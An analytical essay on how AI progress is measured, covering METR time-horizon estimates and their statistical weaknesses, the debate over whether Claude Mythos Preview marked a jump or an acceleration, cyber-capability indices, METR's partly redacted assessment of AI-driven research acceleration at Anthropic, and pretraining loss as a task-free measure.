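A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the data that were longer than eight hours.

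The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress. With a measurement this imprecise, a jump of several months could go unnoticed, or ordinary progress could look like a jump. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises both estimates, but METR still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

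Running each task six times provides less information than six independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. The amount of information about long tasks therefore depends mostly on how many different long tasks the suite contains.

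The results also become more sensitive to the statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Because an error like this affects the newest models most, it can distort a trend even when the tasks and models stay the same.

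METR reached the limit of the suite in May, when it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Only five tasks in the suite were that long. The estimate is a lower bound, so it places Mythos Preview at or near the top but doesn't show how large the jump was. The model could be slightly better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new suite, compared with 6 of the 14 longest in the old one. The published intervals are calculated as if every human time were exact, even when it is an expert's guess. The narrower interval for Opus 4.5 therefore leaves out the uncertainty in the human times, which had grown.

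### The suite of November 2026

METR's next suite, TH2, contains much longer tasks. The first results were published on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them.

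The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two that METR had found on the January suite, which were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. It therefore does not indicate further acceleration. The gap between the two January figures also shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the year in which the trend line starts.

Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and the new result of about 40 hours come from different suites, so the gap between them may partly reflect the change of tasks. Taken at face value, the gap is 1.7 doublings, or about six months of progress at the new pace. In January, a smaller change of tasks moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

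The new suite relies even more on estimated human completion times. According to Faisal, most of its times are estimates, which is hard to avoid when one successful attempt may take an expert weeks. If the estimates for week-long tasks are double the true times, the measured horizons of models that reach those tasks will also be about twice as long as they should be. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that error makes a model appear 3.6 months ahead of trend. It would affect the newest models most, so it would look like a jump or an acceleration.

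Cotra's forecasts help show how surprising the November result is. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, after seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours. The reported horizon of a working week is near the top of her first range and well below her second guess. She made both forecasts with the earlier kind of software task in mind, so the November suite is not quite a fair test of either.

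### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of the January suite, using results from 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from both its human time and which models solved it. They allowed any relationship between time and difficulty in which difficulty did not fall as tasks got longer.

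The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A made-up example shows how this can create a jump. Suppose making a task ten times as long normally adds one unit of difficulty, but going from 2 to 30 minutes adds only 0.2 units. Suppose also that each new model gains 0.2 units of ability. Six successive models then have horizons of 0.8, 1.3, 2, 30, 48 and 75 minutes. Most releases multiply the horizon by about 1.6, but one multiplies it by 15. That release is about five releases ahead of the earlier trend, even though ability rose by the same amount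 each time.

The reverse can happen where the curve is steep. Slightly longer tasks are much harder there, so an unusually large gain in ability may add little to a model's horizon. A jump in horizon is therefore good evidence of a jump in ability only if difficulty rises with task length about as steeply there as it did over the earlier part of the trend.

METR's published chart does not contain a leap as large as the one in the example, because its fit forces the relationship to be straight. Nguyen and Fithian found that the chart is very close to a plot of ability. Their own ability estimates, which are not measured in minutes, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). Their corrected horizons matched METR's less well. So far, METR's chart has therefore been a better guide to how much models have improved than to the exact length of task they can complete.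 The amount of improvement is also more useful for studying sudden progress.

The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while those of the strongest models barely change. Nguyen and Fithian also tested their method on families of tasks left out of the fit. It predicted success better than a straight line on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

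This may help explain why GPT-4's horizons moved so much in January. If a straight line is the wrong shape, the point where it crosses 50% depends on how many tasks lie in each part of the range, even though the method was supposed to make the mix of tasks less important. Adding tasks can then move a model's horizon even if the model does as well as before on every kind of task.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship, though nearly straight so far, could become flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the current range. Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging among themselves, because each step depends on the last, but teams routinely break projects of several months into parts that take a few weeks. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might soon manage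 projects of almost any length, so its horizon would rise sharply after a small gain in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Even so, a sudden rise from weeks to years would be weaker evidence of a breakthrough than a rise by the same multiple from one hour.

### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) reanalyzed the trend using the same tasks and AI results, but allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

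These results are compatible because a constant error in the human times cancels out when models are compared. If every human time is 2.3 times too short, so is every horizon, and correcting the error raises the trend line without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, the corrected trend reaches any given horizon about five months earlier. A model's lead in months over the trend set by the other models stays the same.

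The choice of people whose times are used to measure task length has an even larger effect of the same kind. When Kwa and colleagues tried real software repairs from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At the same pace of progress, AI would therefore be able to replace an experienced maintainer 10 to 18 months later than the contractors' times suggest. This choice does not affect whether progress looks sudden, as long as the ratio between the two groups' times is similar for short and long tasks.

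Leaving out failed attempts introduces another error. METR averages only the successes, although a person who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. METR agrees that doing so would lengthen the measured times, but left the failures out because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. If one model's horizon rose by 28% and its successor's by 47%, the gap between them would change by only a fifth of a doubling.

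An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. One such error would occur if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Those people would finish faster than average, so METR would underestimate both the length of the long tasks and the growth in horizons. Estimated times for untimed tasks could bias the slope in either direction. METR accepts that it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025 for this reason, because models began to reach the range where most human times are estimates.

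The reanalysis therefore supports the growth rate for a fixed set of tasks. It doesn't show that another set would give the same rate. METR's change of suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments.

### The same method on other kinds of work

METR changed its tasks more drastically in July 2025, when it applied the method to nine benchmarks from several fields. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. A model that quadrupled its horizon would represent five months of progress at the fastest rate and nearly three years at the slowest. METR describes the trends as similarly exponential but with very different horizons.

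Some of this variation may come from how researchers obtained the human times. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with estimated times, Kwa and colleagues found a shorter doubling time than on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the estimates may be too low for the easier repairs, which would make early models' horizons look too short and later growth look too steep.

A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the other benchmarks add little independent support for METR's trend, because many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are also guesses, their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI developers train their models intensively for all of them. This is a fair objection to treating agreement between benchmarks as confirmation of the trend. It applies less to the differences between benchmarks, because shared errors would tend to make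 their trends look alike.

The method barely works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR tried it on questions about videos, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. The fitted curve is then almost flat, so a tiny improvement can move the 50% crossing a long way. OpenAI had a similar result with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. METR notes that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate, for reasons that are still unclear.

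*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the people used for comparison, the kind of task and the attempts available for each model. A second formula, in which success decays exponentially with human time, ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude, but this agreement is too rough to support a claim that one model jumped several months ahead.

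## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's rate of progress

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected organisations, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Some outsiders agreed, while others saw ordinary progress or a level that OpenAI had already reached. Much of the disagreement came from which tasks people used, and some from which models they compared.

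### The slope ratio on Anthropic's index

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview on the AECI, its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal results, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

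To look for a change of pace, Anthropic kept only its models that had set a new record. It chose one of them as a breakpoint, fitted a line to the records on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. A third breakpoint gave a ratio between these two.

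The higher ratio is based on two months of progress and essentially one new model. Over such a short period, the ratio depends heavily on when a company chooses to announce its models. Suppose the earlier trend was 13.6 points a year and a new model scores 8 points more than its predecessor. If the company announces it two months after the predecessor, the slope between them is 48 points a year, or 3.5 times the trend. If the company announces it after six months instead, the slope is 16 points a year, or 1.2 times the trend. Time ahead of trend is a steadier measure because it falls only by the four months of delay, from about five months to one.

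When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it published how far both models lay from the trend. It drew a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 lay 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which is within the margin of error.

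Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record. This is a weakness of the test, which in April could not distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. If progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, no model on the old trend would have beaten Mythos Preview for about five months, and the ratio would not have changed during that time. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

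Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's error bars were wide. Anthropic was most uncertain about the selection of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have emphasised the model's strengths more or less. It used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracked and conceded that this was a selection too.

Anthropic also tested the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable under these tests, but adds in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and the method. An upward bend is therefore much better supported than any particular ratio. The exact ratio mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and the two published ratios fall on either side of two. The threshold counts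 only acceleration caused by AI, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed it. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people involved.

### Five research tasks, five different patterns

The system card also contains results on tasks that Anthropic had used to test whether models could speed up AI research. They come from the same three models, and show how little a single word such as "leap" conveys:

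| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small, heavily used program (times faster) | 252 | 190 | 399 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model (times faster) | 16.5 | 34 | 51.9 |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (% of complex tests passed) | 69.4 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| An internal research suite (score) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

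Mythos Preview continued a steady series on language-model training, gaining about 18 points after an earlier gain of about 17. On the robot task, its gain was almost seven times the previous one. On the first task, the choice of supporting software made more difference than the change of model. The results look like a jump after a setback, but Opus 4.6 reached 427 with an experimental set of software, more than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard set.

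Anthropic no longer treats the suite as evidence about its safety threshold, because recent models exceed the best human results on which it was based. Each task in the table either has no maximum score or has one that models were still far enough below for the task to be useful. Anthropic has stopped reporting tasks whose scores are capped and no longer distinguish recent models.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

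The technology writer Ramez Naam replied that Mythos Preview looked much less remarkable beside other companies' models. With the help of Claude Opus, he converted its AECI score to the scale of the public ECI and argued that Anthropic was catching up with other developers. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to his method.

Such a conversion warrants caution because it takes the relationship between the two scales from models scored on both and extends it to a model that lies above nearly all of them. If the internal benchmarks space out the strongest models differently from the public ones, the converted score will be wrong for that model. Most of Naam's converted scores for older models matched their public scores, but at least one, for Claude 3 Opus, did not.

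Naam's broader point, that the size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against, does not depend on his conversion. Suppose a company's models have been running four months behind the best in the industry, and its next model is five months ahead of the company's own trend. That model is only one month ahead of the industry's trend. Both figures are correct, and both come from the same tasks. Anthropic's trend is the right comparison for judging whether Anthropic has found a better way to train models, and the industry's is the right one for judging whether the world has suddenly gained a more capable AI.

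### The cyber index

Anthropic's most dramatic claims concerned cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) independently checks them by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, using much the same method as the general ECI. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack.

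Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Both leads are measured against the same uncertain trend line, so the slight overlap between the intervals does not mean the models are equal. If the true trend is higher than estimated, both leads shrink but the gap between the models remains.

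Other people had compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 and found them about equally capable. According to Epoch AI, one reason is that some testers had evaluated only an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy saved partway through development). That checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was stronger.

The other reason was saturation. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran on all ten tries, so a rival could at best have tied with it.

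CyberGym, a much larger suite of 1,507 historical flaws, left more room for scores to rise, but perhaps not much. Anthropic originally reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, it later revised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%, which would shrink the gap from 16 points to 9 if the Mythos Preview score stayed the same. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the flaws were described too vaguely to tell which flaw was meant, so it treated 95% as the maximum score. It suspects the real maximum is lower and the benchmark is essentially saturated.

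### Where the seven months came from

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two suites that became available after the first comparisons with GPT-5.5. Other large contributions came from simulated computer networks built by the UK AI Security Institute and from an Anthropic benchmark of flawed financial programs. If Epoch AI had built its index a few months earlier, fewer tests could have separated the two models, and the lead would probably have looked smaller or more uncertain.

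The new suites are better suited to this purpose, but they also involve assumptions. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, and a model succeeds only if it gains full control of the program. Its builders told Epoch AI that this was possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws, so Epoch AI counted success on 65% as a perfect score. It tried other maximums, and any value of at least 50% gave similar results. ExploitBench gives partial credit according to how many of 16 steps towards full control a model achieves, so it can register progress that ExploitGym would count as failure.

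The index also mixes scoring rules. Some benchmarks give a model a single try at each task, while others count a task as solved if any of eight, twelve or sixteen tries succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent tries would score 5% under the first rule and 56% with sixteen tries. This causes little distortion within the index as long as every model on a benchmark is scored by the same rule, because allowing more tries lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty. When OpenAI changed the set-up of one of its suites between o3 and GPT-5, Epoch AI entered the old and new results as two separate benchmarks.

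A suite can also contain fewer distinct tasks than it appears to. Anthropic built a test from crashes in the Firefox browser, with 50 starting points and five tries at each. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes, across the starting points, relied on the same two flaws, so the 250 tries gave much less evidence about the range of the model's skill than 250 tries on different flaws would have. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did best. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, scored higher than it had on the full version, apparently because it no longer put effort into two flaws that it could recognise but not exploit. Removing the flaws affected the two models differently, so the size of the gap between them depended on whether the flaws were included.

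### Finding flaws is harder to measure

Finding an unknown flaw is a separate skill from exploiting a known one. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at public records of flaws instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This spike coincided with the release of Mythos Preview.

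Spending rose at the same time. Anthropic's programme offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI had its own programme. A rise of 262% means that organisations recorded 3.6 times as many flaws. If the number of flaws found were proportional to the amount of searching, 3.6 times as much searching would produce the whole rise without any improvement in the models. The relationship is unlikely to be that simple, since the easiest flaws are found first, but the recorded total does not show how much of the rise came from better models and how much from larger budgets. Separating the two would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget.

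Curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, was close to a hard test for Mythos Preview. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding flaws. But if curl had very few flaws left, it was like a saturated benchmark, and even a much stronger system would have found little.

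The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this is fairly weak evidence that the small models could have found the flaws themselves.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large improvement in exploit development, but that its advance in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious. A test that counted only the flaws found would not measure either improvement, although both save a great deal of time for the people who check each report.

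### A cyber trend that needed revising twice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures time horizons in the same area, using puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI reports the horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

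The first revision was large for three months of new data. If both estimates had started in late 2024, they would imply that the horizon had grown by about 1.6 doublings by November and 3.4 by February, so it would have had to grow as much in those three months as in the previous year. Part of the change may therefore come from the choice of starting date or the small number of models in the fit. No single model accounts for the revised figure, because leaving out any one model before Mythos Preview gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

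The size of the later break is much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process and generate. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, both models' estimates have very wide margins of error on the upper side.

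AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that their horizons can't be calculated. But recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the limit also makes their advance look smaller.

Mythos Preview barely changes the trend on another suite, METR's software tasks. AISI calculated from METR's results that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.2 months without the model and every 4.0 months with it. This is weak evidence that the model's advance was confined to security, because METR's suite also had too few long tasks and could give only a lower bound for the model's 50% horizon.

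AISI's results also show why the version of a model matters. AISI first tested one checkpoint of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI could not include the three completions of the second attack in its index because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. A history that gives each named model a single date and score would omit this jump between checkpoints.

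Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) shows that by July both the Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend on the Cyber-ECI. If GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on the index, Anthropic's lead was short, at most three and a half months. A second company's result also makes the jump harder to dismiss as an outlier. But both companies' results rest largely on the same new suites, so they are not independent evidence of how large the advance was.

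The break also makes it harder to forecast when others will catch up. AISI and the security testing company Irregular placed GLM 5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. Epoch AI puts this lag at four to seven months, but it was measured at ability levels below the break. If Mythos Preview represented seven extra months of progress, other developers would take seven months longer to reach it if they kept to the old trend, but no longer than before if they made the same jump.

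### One jump or a faster pace

By autumn there were enough new models to revisit the question the slope ratio had left open in April. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR used the AECI to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated that the recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

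Whether this was a lasting change depends partly on which models the graph includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once at Mythos and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He had always been sceptical of that reading and thinks the internal models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

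Anthropic trained one of the internal models, Model 4, in September and October. According to *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI. Anthropic's best public models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5.

These scores allow a rough check of the competing accounts. Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's chart in April. If progress after that jump had returned to 13.6 points a year, the best model six months later would have scored about 168. It would have scored about 175 at 28.8 points a year, the slope Anthropic found with the break at Opus 4.5, and about 195 at 67.4 points a year, the slope with the break at Opus 4.6. Model 4's score is closest to 175 and well above 168.

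Opus 5.5 also scores more than 6 points above the first prediction, so even the public models' scores fit a single jump less well than the argument requires. This check is approximate because 161 was read from a graph and Anthropic may have refitted the scale since then. Still, a jump of 5.8 points followed by a return to the old rate would match the autumn scores only if there were errors of several points, all in the same direction.

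A jump and an acceleration can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models and trend lines. A substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. So did a version with a slope ratio of 1.69, in which the steeper slope began ten weeks after the early checkpoint to allow time for the model to affect research. In both versions, the pace increased, but part of the total gain came from a single jump.

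Two of the internal models may add little new evidence. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes them to be other checkpoints of those models. Each one's score differs from that of its public counterpart by less than 2 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, they nearly duplicate points already on the graph, and most of the new information comes from Model 4.

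Mythos Preview may also have belonged to a larger class of model than the Opus series. A company that adds a larger class can gain several points at once without making faster progress at any given model size. Comparing models within one class avoids this problem, and Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend. But dprkay found that the later models outside the Mythos series had a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The smaller class may have been catching up because it was trained on the larger one's outputs. It cannot keep improving that much faster for long, because it would soon overtake the larger class.

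### The choice of models and the choice of tasks

The published estimates vary for several different reasons:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
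| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval around 1.9, from 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty over which models to include in the fit, so the true range is wider.

In the second row, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed task difficulty is distributed, even though the models' answers stayed the same. Changing the assumption stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, just as converting percentages to log-odds can straighten a curve. According to Brinsa, METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores therefore fit a slight increase in pace nearly as well as a near-tripling. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models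 About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the upper end of the scale depend more on such assumptions.

The third row uses the same kind of index but different models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also gives a figure of 1.4 for models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how capable its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that rivals' scores overstate their capability.

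A slow start for Anthropic would have a similar effect on the ratio. A recent pace of 29 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15.3 points, but only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 20.7. A company that had been improving unusually slowly can double its pace and still improve no faster than its rivals.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist extends this into a fuller catching-up argument. He or she argues that the near-doubling of the industry's pace on the public ECI in 2024 was an acceleration by OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. The second acceleration did not compound the first, since the best models are not now improving at four times the original rate. Anthropic's change may therefore be the same one OpenAI had made a year earlier,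 when it began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning.

Anthropic may have caught up by adopting a rival's older method, which is a serious alternative to the idea that AI itself has sped up the company's research. It fits the timing of the two bends and the smaller ratio for the whole industry. But if Anthropic were only catching up, the industry's pace would not have changed, and METR estimates that it rose by a factor of 1.4. That increase could reflect a modest general acceleration, or simply that Anthropic reached the frontier with a steeper slope than OpenAI's. Nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's slope was already somewhat steeper before either company accelerated. If the pace stays where it is, benchmark results will not easily distinguish the two explanations. A second bend in Anthropic's own trend would be strong evidence against catching up, since the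 company can adopt a rival's old method only once.

### What METR could not publish

METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and it based this judgement on more than the AECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

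METR's main conclusion is more credible than it would be if it rested on the AECI ratio alone, because METR's staff saw a range of evidence and most of them, though not all, reached the same view. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot check whether the other measures share the AECI's problems with saturation or the choice of baseline.

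The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. EconoTimes reports that METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that METR thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply scaled up training compute faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds the report convincing enough to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, and she notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

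Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed once. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The 0.03 gap between that estimate and the threshold of two is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so the estimate does not establish which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

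METR also relied on Anthropic for the scores. It worked from the company's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so nobody outside the company had tested Model 4 on a suite that Anthropic had not chosen. Model 4's results are the strongest evidence for a faster pace of progress rather than a single jump.

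## Pretraining loss as a measure without tasks

Benchmarks, indices and time horizons start from a list of tasks, whereas pretraining loss needs only text the model has never seen. Nobody has to write questions, set a pass mark or time human experts, so a bend in a loss curve looks like better evidence of a real change than a bend in a benchmark curve. AI companies rarely publish loss figures, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a loss curve for their own models.

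### From probabilities to a loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate a model's loss. The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability of "chocolate", takes its natural logarithm and drops the minus sign. Averaging this over all the tokens in the text gives the loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%, their losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

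In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for treating pretraining loss as a measure of intelligence. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, because an efficient code gives short labels to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens. A model with a loss of 0.99 could compress text to about 1.43 bits per token, and one with a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data. On this view, benchmark scores are varied results of one underlying process, which loss measures directly.

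The argument is plausible because predicting text well often requires the ability itself. For example, to give a high probability to the last line of a correct calculation, a model more or less has to do the calculation. But much of what makes text predictable is spelling, formatting and stock phrases, and getting better at predicting those also lowers the loss.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

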